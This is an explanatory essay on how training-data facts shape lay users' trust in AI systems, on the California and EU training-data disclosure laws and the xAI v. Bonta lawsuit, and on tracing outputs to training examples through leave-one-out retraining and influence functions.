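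## Experiments in which people were shown facts about the training data

Few people will ever audit a dataset, so for a job applicant or a nurse to learn about the data behind an AI system, someone has to select facts and present them in a form that outsiders can understand. A few research groups have tested how people respond to such facts. They usually describe an AI system to volunteers, show them facts about its training data and ask what they think of the system.

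### A datasheet for the public

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted the datasheet's questions, which Gebru and colleagues had written mainly for developers, into a web page for lay users. The page sorts its questions and answers into five categories: collection, demographics, recommended uses, potential issues and general information. Readers open the categories that interest them.

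The researchers first interviewed 17 people about an early version of the page. Nine did not know that AI systems could be unfair, and one reasoned that computers are accurate and so should be fair. Sixteen thought that such a page could affect their trust in a system. The two machine learning experts in the group had doubts. One feared that the public would not understand the information, and that a section on potential issues would lead people to complain whether or not the system was unfair.

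The interviewees also rated each answer. Anik and Bunt then dropped three questions that people had understood but not found useful: who made the dataset, who paid for it and who maintains it. This kept the page short, but a fact can matter even if lay readers see no use for it. For BookCorpus, readers would have learned from the maintenance answer that nobody was publishing corrections.

### Four imaginary systems

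The main study had 27 participants: ten beginners, eight people with a background in computing or engineering, and nine "experts", who might have taken only one machine learning course. Each person read about four imaginary systems and their training data. The data looked fairly balanced for two of the systems, one that assesses university applications and one that identifies speakers by voice. Anik and Bunt included obvious flaws in the data for the other two, which recommend bail decisions and read facial expressions. These flaws included small samples, lopsided demographics and notes about earlier problems.

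| Median score (range of the scale) | Balanced data | Flawed data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6 to 42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.0 |

All four differences were statistically significant. But the midpoint of the trust scale is 24, so the typical participant still leaned slightly towards trusting the systems whose data the researchers had deliberately made look bad.

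The data may not account for the whole difference. The bail and facial expression systems always had the flawed data, so anyone who dislikes the idea of a computer recommending bail would also have lowered those scores. Swapping the descriptions for half of the participants would have separated the two effects. Still, 22 of the 27 people interviewed said the contents of the explanations had affected their trust, which suggests that the data mattered.

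The study also had no group that read about the systems without any explanation. Anik and Bunt left it out because earlier studies had found that people respond well to explanations, and they preferred to cover more scenarios. If people without an explanation would have given the flawed systems a trust score of 32, then the facts about the data made readers warier. If they would have given 22, then the facts made readers more trusting, even though they described many flaws. And because none of the systems existed, the scores couldn't be compared with real accuracy. The study shows that facts about training data change people's judgments, but not that they improve them.

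Expertise made no significant difference to any of the scores. Median trust was 28.0 for beginners, 26.75 for the middle group and 31.5 for experts. But each group had eight to ten people, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

In the interviews, 18 people named demographics as the most influential part of the page. Everyone wanted such explanations for high-stakes systems, but 22 saw no need for them in low-stakes ones such as video recommendations. Most said the page helped them judge fairness at least to some extent. Six said it wasn't enough, and three of those, all experts, also wanted to know which factors the system used in its decisions.

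Some reactions had little to do with the quality of the data. One participant, who had assumed that a clever algorithm processed the data, lost trust after reading that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had helped. Paying people to do such work is routine, so their involvement was a poor reason to trust the system less.

### Trust in disclosure itself

Five of the 27 participants said they trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed, which they took as a sign that the organisation was being open. The organisation was fictional, and Anik and Bunt had altered or invented some of the facts. A company with poor data might also gain trust by publishing a neatly presented page about it.

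Anik and Bunt took up this risk in later work. Their position paper *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023) proposed using training dataset explanations to study the harm that explanations in general can do. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026) then compared short and detailed versions of the same core content in an experiment with 32 people. The detailed versions led to higher ratings for trust, fairness and perceived understanding, and people preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Revealing the text only when a reader asked for it did not reliably reduce that effort.

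The paper recommends embracing detail. A second position paper by the same researchers, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), is more cautious about the same results. Anik and Bunt warn that a long explanation may leave people feeling that they understand a system better than they do. Participants had read some parts and skipped others, possibly looking for support for their first impressions. The researchers had measured actual understanding by asking people to list each system's advantages and disadvantages and checking the answers. They consider this a weak test, because people can draw different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. So it is unclear whether the readers who trusted the systems more had good reason to.

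Smaller cues can have a similar effect. In an experiment with 597 people, reported in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled the data, were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (2023), Chen and Sundar showed 430 people a selection of labelled faces from the training data of a supposed emotion-reading system. Accurate labels made the data seem more credible, which raised trust, except when the system then gave racially biased results.

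A handful of examples is weak evidence about a large dataset. Even if 20 images drawn at random are all correctly labelled, about 14% of the rest could still be mislabelled, according to the calculation auditors use for samples with no errors. Images that a company picks itself are even weaker evidence.

### A dataset that looks balanced

People may also fail to notice a flaw in training data they are shown. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, ran three online experiments with 769 people and a prototype that classified facial expressions. In one, the happy faces in the training data were white and the sad faces were Black. In another, all the faces were white. For the third, they recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared both designs with their opposites and with a mixed set.

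Most participants noticed no bias in any of the three experiments, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Black participants were more likely to notice it, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

This seems to conflict with Anik and Bunt's finding that people could spot biases, but the tasks were different. Anik and Bunt gave participants charts, percentages and a list of known problems, so somebody had already done much of the interpretation. Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants had to find the pattern in a set of pictures.

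Charts might not have helped. Suppose a dataset has 500 happy white faces and 500 sad Black faces. Separate charts of race and emotion would each show an even split, but a model could get every label right by using race alone. Only a table of race against emotion would reveal this shortcut. Anik and Bunt's participants relied most on demographics, and a demographics page for this dataset could falsely reassure people.

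Participants did notice when the system classified white faces well and Black faces badly, and they then largely ignored the training data. Chen, Jang and Sundar treat this reliance on results as a cognitive limitation, but it is also partly sensible, because a system's performance for a group is more direct evidence than its training data. Outside an experiment, however, people usually see only a few results, and Dana would see only her own.

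The evidence for simpler facts is more encouraging. *Testing the effectiveness of using psychology-intuitive information to promote responsible AI* (Antonicelli, Balagué and Safra, 2026) reports five studies with more than 1,000 people. Telling participants about the quantity and quality of the training data could bring their perceptions of an algorithm closer to its actual reliability. Anik and Bunt's design could not produce this kind of result. But quantity is only a rough guide, because Dana's bank could collect a million loan records and still have almost none from self-employed people.

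### Nurses and a diabetes model

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) let healthcare workers change the data as well as judge it. The system predicted diabetes from eight features in the records of 768 Pima women. The dataset has known faults, including extreme values and suspiciously many zeros. The model was initially 80% accurate on test patients.

In the quantitative study, 70 people with experience of caring for diabetes patients had 15 minutes to raise that figure. They could drop features, exclude patients outside a chosen range or accept automatic corrections, and the system then retrained the model. Each person had one of three dashboards:

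- a data dashboard, with the spread of each feature, a list of unusual values and a score for data quality (25 people)
- a model dashboard, with SHAP scores for the whole model and decision rules from a surrogate (27 people)
- a combined dashboard with all of this (18 people)

The researchers compared the final accuracies with a Mann–Whitney test, which depends on how often a member of one group does better than a member of another. Their published statistics imply these win rates, with ties counting as half a win:

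| Comparison | Wins for the first group | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined against model only | 78% | 0.001 |
| Combined against data only | 68% | 0.004 |
| Data only against model only | 63% | 0.102 |

The second p-value looks like a misprint. With groups of 25 and 18, the published test statistic gives about 0.04, which is above the threshold of 0.0167 that the researchers had set to allow for three comparisons. There is therefore good evidence that people with SHAP scores and rules did better when they also had facts about the data, but weaker evidence that people with facts about the data did better when they also had the scores. The difference between the data-only and model-only dashboards was not significant. The paper also reports that 59.25% of the data group improved the model, compared with 40% of the model group. These percentages are hard to rely on because they appear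 to be swapped: 59.25% fits the size of the model group (16 of 27), and 40% fits the size of the data group (10 of 25).

The three dashboards produced no significant differences in trust, in how well people felt they understood the system, or in their answers to questions that tested their understanding. The combined dashboard took more effort to use. The group that used it also improved the model more, which Bhattacharya and colleagues would have missed if they had asked only about trust and understanding, as many studies do.

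Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers help explain the result. Sixteen said explanations of the model were not enough or gave them nothing to act on. They already had views about which measurements matter in diabetes, so a ranking of features was of little use. One person with the model dashboard saw the accuracy rise after a change and couldn't tell why. Another, looking at the extreme values, suspected the zeros came from a fault in the system and not from the patients. The same suspicion would have been useful with the pneumonia records, where zero could mean a normal value or a missing one.

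Better accuracy in this task doesn't guarantee a better model. Participants could try several changes and keep the one with the highest score, so a high score could reflect luck as well as judgment. Testing the final models on new patients would have shown how much of the gain was real. Deleting records also can't add people who are missing from the dataset. The participants came from the University of Maribor in Slovenia, and none of their changes could have given the model data about Slovenian men.

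Control over the data seems to be useful in itself. With every dashboard, manual changes succeeded more often than automatic corrections. In the data group, 64% of manual attempts raised the accuracy, compared with 43% of automatic ones. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), a follow-up with 74 healthcare experts, also found that direct control improved the model's performance without reducing trust or understanding. But in the earlier study, six of the ten interviewees who had the model dashboard were wary of making manual changes, because a mistake could make the predictions worse. Some suggested that colleagues approve any change first.

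*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) studied what developers want from tools that link a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Developers can edit the training data, unlike most people affected by an AI system.

### Making a case against a system

Someone who can't repair a system might still want to know whether it suits people like them. In Anik and Bunt's 2021 study, two experts looked for their own group in the demographics. One said that an Indian applicant might doubt an admissions model if only 1% of its data came from Indians. Checking the percentage is reasonable, but it isn't enough to judge the model, because 1% of 1,000 records is ten people, while 1% of a million is 10,000, which may be plenty. The model's error rate for Indian applicants would show more directly whether it suits them. Dana couldn't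 check even the percentage of self-employed people in the bank's data, because the bank never recorded self-employment.

No one in these experiments was asked to contest a real decision. In the closest study, *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024), 39 people criticised an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. Anik and Bunt found that the format could affect what people emphasised and how accurate their criticisms were. A summary on Anik's website, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), adds that readers of the story connected more of the issues, while those who used the questions were more precise but missed problems they hadn't thought to ask about. Dana would have the same difficulty with the questions, since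 she has no reason to suspect that the bank's staff once turned self-employed people away.

Even if she found out about the gap in the data, she could use it to contest her refusal only if she also knew that her one year in the job had counted against her in the model's decision. Some researchers now offer people both kinds of information. In *Better Together*, Schmude and colleagues (2025) let AI novices choose among facts about a system's data, its technical details, its use and its context.

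Dana would also need someone to receive her complaint. In their 2026 position paper, Anik and Bunt argue that an explanation should offer at least one suitable next step, such as reporting a concern or passing a case to a human. Their experiments offered no such step, so they didn't test whether people would take it. The expert who worried in 2021 that a list of issues would provoke complaints may have been right, but for someone in Dana's position, that is a good reason to publish the list.

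People with more power over a system might benefit more from the same explanation of its training data. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, suggest testing such explanations on journalists and on organisations that buy AI systems. For example, a bank choosing a ready-made loan model could reject one trained almost entirely on salaried borrowers, or ask the seller how often the model was wrong about self-employed people.

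## Training-data disclosure laws in California and the European Union

California and the European Union now require AI companies to publish some information about their training data. Most dataset makers have documented their data by choice, and they have often left out how they collected it or whether anyone consented. A bank that asks about a loan model's training data depends on the seller's willingness to answer. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later.

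### Who has to publish in California

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to describe a generative AI system's training data on their websites before making the system available to Californians, even for free. The requirement also covers systems released since January 2022. The bill defines a developer as a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for members of the public to use.

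Any update that materially changes how a system works or performs requires new documentation. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) explains that this covers companies that fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on other data). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone can download.

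The law covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text, images or audio. Dana's bank uses a model that returns a probability, so the bank would not have to publish anything, and neither would the makers of the pneumonia model. The law also does not cover a generative tool that a hospital builds only for its own medical staff, because the definition of "members of the public" excludes them.

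Three kinds of generative system are exempt: those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, those that only operate aircraft in the national airspace, and those developed for national security or defence and available only to a federal body.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a state assembly committee expected officials to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's justice department has requested money to do so.

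### OpenAI's 270 words

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with at least twelve kinds of information. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in about 270 words. Here are the twelve categories with its answers, mostly paraphrased:

| What the law requires | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers |
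| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| Number of data points, which can be a range | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any copyright, trademark or patent applies | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some are in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Some data come from partners |
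| Whether the data include personal information | Some may |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of customers) | Some may |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| When the developer first used the data | 2021 |
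| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI discloses in its summary that it trains on material from its users and on AI-generated data, which some users may not have known. It doesn't name any datasets, websites or publishers. The law requires the summary to state whether the data include personal information, but OpenAI writes only that they "may", which barely answers the question.

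The summary's dates are also puzzling, because OpenAI was using datasets well before 2021. It trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus in 2018 and released GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI may have meant the datasets for systems that the law covers, those released since 2022, but it doesn't explain this in the summary. It also describes every system in one statement, so readers can't tell which data was used for which system.

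xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, put its disclosure in a document that is mainly about something else. The framework that xAI (2025) published at the end of December deals mostly with catastrophic risks, and its introduction cites a different California law, on the safety of advanced models. Someone looking for the training data has to get past long passages on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The disclosure itself names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and material from third parties, according to Popular AI.

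Supporters in the state senate hoped the documentation would help people identify and reduce bias, but none of the twelve categories covers which groups the data represent or leave out. If Dana's bank had to complete the list for its loan records, it could report 1,000 records from its own files, with personal information, repayment labels and collection dates. That answer would be far more precise than OpenAI's, but readers still wouldn't learn from it that the bank's staff used to turn self-employed people away.

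### The EU's two duties

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit scoring, so the high-risk rules would apply to Dana's bank if it were in the EU.

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its training data properly, which includes tracking where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what they assumed the data measure. The provider must also look for likely biases and gaps, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. To comply, the bank would have to compare its past borrowers with its current applicants, and might then discover that the self-employed are missing from its data.

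Under Article 11, the provider records all this in technical documentation. An annex lists the contents, including "datasheets" that describe the training data, their provenance and how the provider selected them. But the documentation is for regulators, and Dana has no right to read it. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

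Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The Commission released a template for this summary in July 2025. It divides sources into six categories: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, data crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and other sources.

Its most demanding question is about web domains. A provider is supposed to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that had scraped 5 million domains would list 500,000, and a newspaper could check the list for its own domain. The owner of a small blog would learn less, because a blog missing from the list might still be among the 4.5 million unlisted domains.

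### The form for GPT-6 Astra

The domain field in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives only types of site, such as technical repositories, legal and government resources, and "region-specific portals". The summary lists no domains, so the newspaper could not look up its own.

The rest of the form is more informative than OpenAI's California statement. The training text totaled more than 10 trillion tokens and came partly from Common Crawl, which was also a source for C4 and LAION-5B. OpenAI used its models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data. It may also have used people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, subject to their privacy settings. According to the form, OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, follows robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers what not to access.

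The same company revealed more when it had a detailed form to complete, as happened with the dataset pages on sites like Hugging Face. But a form can't prevent evasive answers. In the field for whether the provider has commercial licensing agreements with rights holders, OpenAI ticked "Other" instead of yes or no, and wrote that its broad partnerships "may include" access to content that isn't public.

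The two disclosures also seem inconsistent about dates. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but on the EU form it listed the collection period for crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so most likely someone else collected the oldest pages and OpenAI obtained them later. If so, website owners could not have kept those pages out with robots.txt instructions for GPTBot, which did not exist when the copies were made.

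The template's size ranges are too wide to be very useful. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compares several companies' summaries and finds that the questions about sources reveal real differences, while the ranges often group very different models together. The top range for text would cover both a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion. xAI selects this range in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

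Some details in the forms could matter to people whose data may have been used. According to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6*, the extra training for Grok 4.6 used "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor is a popular AI coding tool, so programmers who use it now have reason to ask whether their own work was included. The same document lists images from the social network X among the sources for Grok 4.5.

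### Since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The clearest change so far is that companies publish earlier relative to a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. OpenAI completed the form for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, the day before that model reached the EU market. xAI's first form, for Grok 4.5, is dated six days before the model's EU release.

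The timing suggests that the two companies completed the forms because they faced possible fines, though two is a small sample. OpenAI hasn't yet published a list of domains, and the Commission's response to that omission will show how much detail the law requires in practice. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

In August 2026, Japan adopted a code that developers are not legally required to follow.

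### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California in December 2025, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. The defendant is the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In January, xAI asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against the company while the case continued.

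xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) begins with trade secrets. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because rivals don't know them. Publishing them would destroy that value, and AB 2013 offers no compensation.

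The motion gives the example of companies that train AI on legal documents. Most would think of the courts' own websites, but one company might find useful material on a less obvious site, such as Justia. If it had to name Justia as a source, its competitors would go there too.

California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal, according to Popular AI. The research institute LawAI similarly argues that if xAI had invented a better way to filter data, it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method. The company in the legal example could likewise write "public legal websites" without naming Justia. xAI answers that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

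LawAI's argument is persuasive for summaries as vague as OpenAI's, which can hardly help a competitor. But the same vagueness makes a summary less useful to everyone else. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company used her drawings needs the names of the websites it collected data from, which the company may want to keep secret.

xAI also argues that consumers have no use for such information, since they lack the expertise to judge a dataset and care mostly about how well a model performs. It points out that it already publishes test results. The experiments on training-data explanations give this argument some support: readers changed their opinions of a system after learning about its data, but the main study couldn't show that their judgments had improved. Test results are often better evidence of whether a model works. They can't tell an author whether a company copied her book,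 however, and consumers aren't the only people who read these documents. Researchers do have the expertise.

xAI's second main argument is that AB 2013 forces it to make particular statements, although the First Amendment protects a speaker's right to stay silent, even about facts. It argues that the law should therefore face "strict scrutiny", under which the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. xAI relies partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, applied this test to a law that made social media companies report on their moderation policies.

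xAI goes further and accuses the state of favouring certain viewpoints, because AB 2013 exempts military and security systems but not, for example, a model for creative writing. It also suspects that California wants to influence what models say by exposing data that the state considers biased.

California responds that a company describing its own product to potential customers is engaged in commercial speech, to which courts apply a less demanding test. Bonta's brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), calls the disclosures "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between models. In *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), a supporting brief, 28 scholars and organisations argue that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell something. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia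 University, also backs the state. On its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that courts should review laws requiring accurate information about commercial products less strictly, and that AB 2013 doesn't appear to burden xAI unduly.

The *X Corp.* precedent applies imperfectly to xAI. The reports in that case covered contentious subjects such as hate speech, and a company's definition of hate speech can amount to an opinion, whereas the size of a dataset is a fact. But some of the twelve categories are less clearly factual, since a company may have to take a position on which of its data are under copyright.

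Finally, xAI says AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI complains that it can't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. This criticism is fair. OpenAI evidently chose a length closer to 100 words, but it's unclear whether the state considers that enough. In a footnote, xAI describes its own disclosure as a precaution that reveals no trade secrets and says it fears California will find it insufficient, so its objection was largely to what the state might demand later.

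### The refused injunction

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. He considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

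The court denied the injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, and did not make a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as saying that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which was not enough for an injunction. The lawyer Loring (2026) likewise stresses that the court did not endorse the law. xAI could still win the lawsuit with more specific evidence about its secrets.

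The company appealed the refusal, and Bernal paused the rest of the case. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and AB 2013 remains in force.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the court applies strict scrutiny and AB 2013 fails it, almost any disclosure law could be at risk. A ruling on vagueness or trade secrets could also strike down AB 2013 but would probably do less damage to other laws.

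Supporters of AB 2013 often compare it with older disclosure rules. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* notes that food manufacturers fought nutrition labels for decades and that drug companies also resisted disclosure. The comparison helps answer the claim that disclosure laws are inherently extreme, but the summaries that AI companies have published so far are harder to verify than nutrition labels. A laboratory can check the sugar content on a cereal label, but nobody outside OpenAI can check a description such as its "a variety of techniques".

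### Scores for openness

A Stanford-led team compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they reveal. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though the team had also changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about.

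Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the same edition, gives xAI zero on two items, one for naming its five largest public data sources and the other for naming its crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Earning the first point need not take much work, since the index's sample answer is a single sentence naming Common Crawl and The Pile, a public collection of text.

These scores predate both AB 2013's first deadline and the EU's enforcement powers. By July 2026, according to Maynard, xAI had reported using all six of the EU template's source categories for Grok 4.5. Many of its answers were general, but they gave more information than the index's researchers had obtained from the company.

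### Contents and reasons

More detailed lists might not solve the problem. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why its makers included it or how anyone could contest their choice. The companies don't explain how their crawlers find and prioritise pages. Research suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. Orr also argues, like other critics, that documentation written after the fact hides the choices the makers could have made differently.

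Orr also thinks the current summaries are poor even as lists. Copyright holders can't use them to find out whether a company used their work, and no one can use them to compare how different datasets affect particular groups of people. Copyright lawsuits have made this worse by giving companies a reason to reveal as little as possible.

The word filter in C4 shows both the strength and the limits of Orr's argument. Under AB 2013, a developer could truthfully report that it had removed pages containing offensive words to improve quality. Readers wouldn't learn that the word list was first compiled for search suggestions, which would be a good reason to question its use. But even a full account of the developer's reasons wouldn't have revealed how much African American English the filter removed, which the developer may not have known. Finding that out took an audit of the removed pages, so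 outsiders need access to the data as well as the reasons.

The case for summaries is that they give people a starting point for investigating a model's training data. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a collection period to check, though not a searchable list of individual works. California's lawyers also expect people to use the summaries to trace possible sources of a model's biases or limitations.

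How much a training-data summary helps an artist find out whether her drawings were used depends on whether it names a source she can look up. "Publicly available data" gives her nothing to search. "Common Crawl" is more useful because anyone can search its index for a website, and researchers can audit its contents. If the site with her drawings isn't there, she can rule out that source. If it is there, she still doesn't know whether OpenAI trained on it, because the company filtered its data first. But she would have a reason to ask the company, or her lawyer would have grounds to request documents in court. A list of domains, which the EU template requires, would tell her more.

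### The right to an explanation

None of these documents would explain an individual decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers such explanations when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person affected by it believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

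If Dana's bank were in the EU, she could use this right to ask why it had refused her. A good answer would include her debt payments and her one year in the job. Article 86 doesn't mention training data, so the bank could probably leave out the 1,000 old loan records. Anyone can read a public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, but it won't help someone understand why a bank or an employer turned them down.

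The EU also handles trade secrets differently when an individual asks for an explanation. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used their personal data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

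AB 2013 has no such procedure, and xAI complains that it can't mark any information as confidential. Letting a regulator read the details in private would address part of that complaint, but it would do little for the illustrator, who would have to rely on the regulator to look for her website.

A regulator might be enough for Dana. She would learn from her Article 86 explanation that the bank had counted her one year in the job against her, although she had done the same work for eight. She could take that to the regulator, which can demand the bank's technical documentation and check whether the bank ever looked for self-employed people in its data.

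## Tracing one output to its training data: influence functions and OLMoTrace

Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused, or most affected, a given output. It would try to identify the past borrowers whose records led the model to mark Dana down, which neither an Article 86 explanation nor the bank's technical documentation would do. Like feature attribution, it explains a single decision, but its explanation consists of training data.

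### Training the model again

The most direct way to measure a record's effect is to delete it, train the model again and see how the output changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. If Dana's score rose from 0.50 to 0.53 when the bank left out a particular defaulter, that record had been lowering her score by 0.03. The bank could repeat this for all 1,000 records because its model is small, but doing the same for C4 would mean training a language model 365 million times.

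Even one retraining can mislead, because training usually involves chance, such as random starting values and a random order for the examples. If Dana's score normally varies by 0.02 from one run to the next, a rise of 0.03 is weak evidence. The bank would have to average several runs or fix every random choice.

Leave-one-out retraining also misses the influence of duplicated examples. Some novels appeared five times in BookCorpus. If a model reproduces a passage from one of them, deleting a single copy may change nothing, since the model can learn the passage from the other four. Each copy then seems to have no effect, even though the five copies together caused the output.

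### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. It uses three quantities:

- The loss, L(z, θ), measures how wrong the model is about an example z. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to make the average loss as low as possible.
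- The gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how quickly that loss would rise if each parameter increased a little.
- The Hessian, H, lists how quickly the gradient of the average loss would itself change as the parameters moved. It measures how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point.

At the lowest point, the gradients of all the examples average to zero, because otherwise a small move would reduce the loss further. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. This adds ε∇L(z, θ) to the average gradient, so the parameters have to move by some amount Δ to bring it back to zero. A small move changes the average gradient by HΔ, so:

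HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that example. For each unit of extra weight, the test loss changes by:

influence of z = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive result means extra weight on z would make the test prediction worse. In a dataset of n examples, each has weight 1/n, so removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/n. Dana never got a loan, so her application has no correct label and so no test loss. An investigator could use the gradient of her score instead.

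The smallest possible model is a single number. Take the data 1, 2 and 9, let the model predict the same θ every time, and let the loss be (θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The effect of removing the 9 comes from these steps:

1. The gradient of its loss is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10.
2. The Hessian is 2.
3. Extra weight on the 9 therefore moves θ at a rate of 10/2 = 5.
4. Removing the 9 means a weight change of −1/3, so θ should fall by 5/3, to about 2.33.

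The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the approximation moves θ in the right direction but only two-thirds of the way. It falls short because it uses the curvature of the loss with all three values present. Removing the 9 also removes a third of that curvature, so θ moves further than the approximation predicts. For a mean of n values, the method finds (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 1,000 values its estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

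The same numbers can be used to estimate the effect on a test loss. If the test value is 0, the loss is 4² = 16 and its gradient is 8. The influence of the 9 is 8 × 5 = 40, so removing it should lower the loss by 40/3, or about 13.3. The loss actually falls from 16 to 1.5² = 2.25, a drop of 13.75. This estimate is closer than the one for θ because the test loss is curved, and the error from treating it as linear partly cancels the error in θ.

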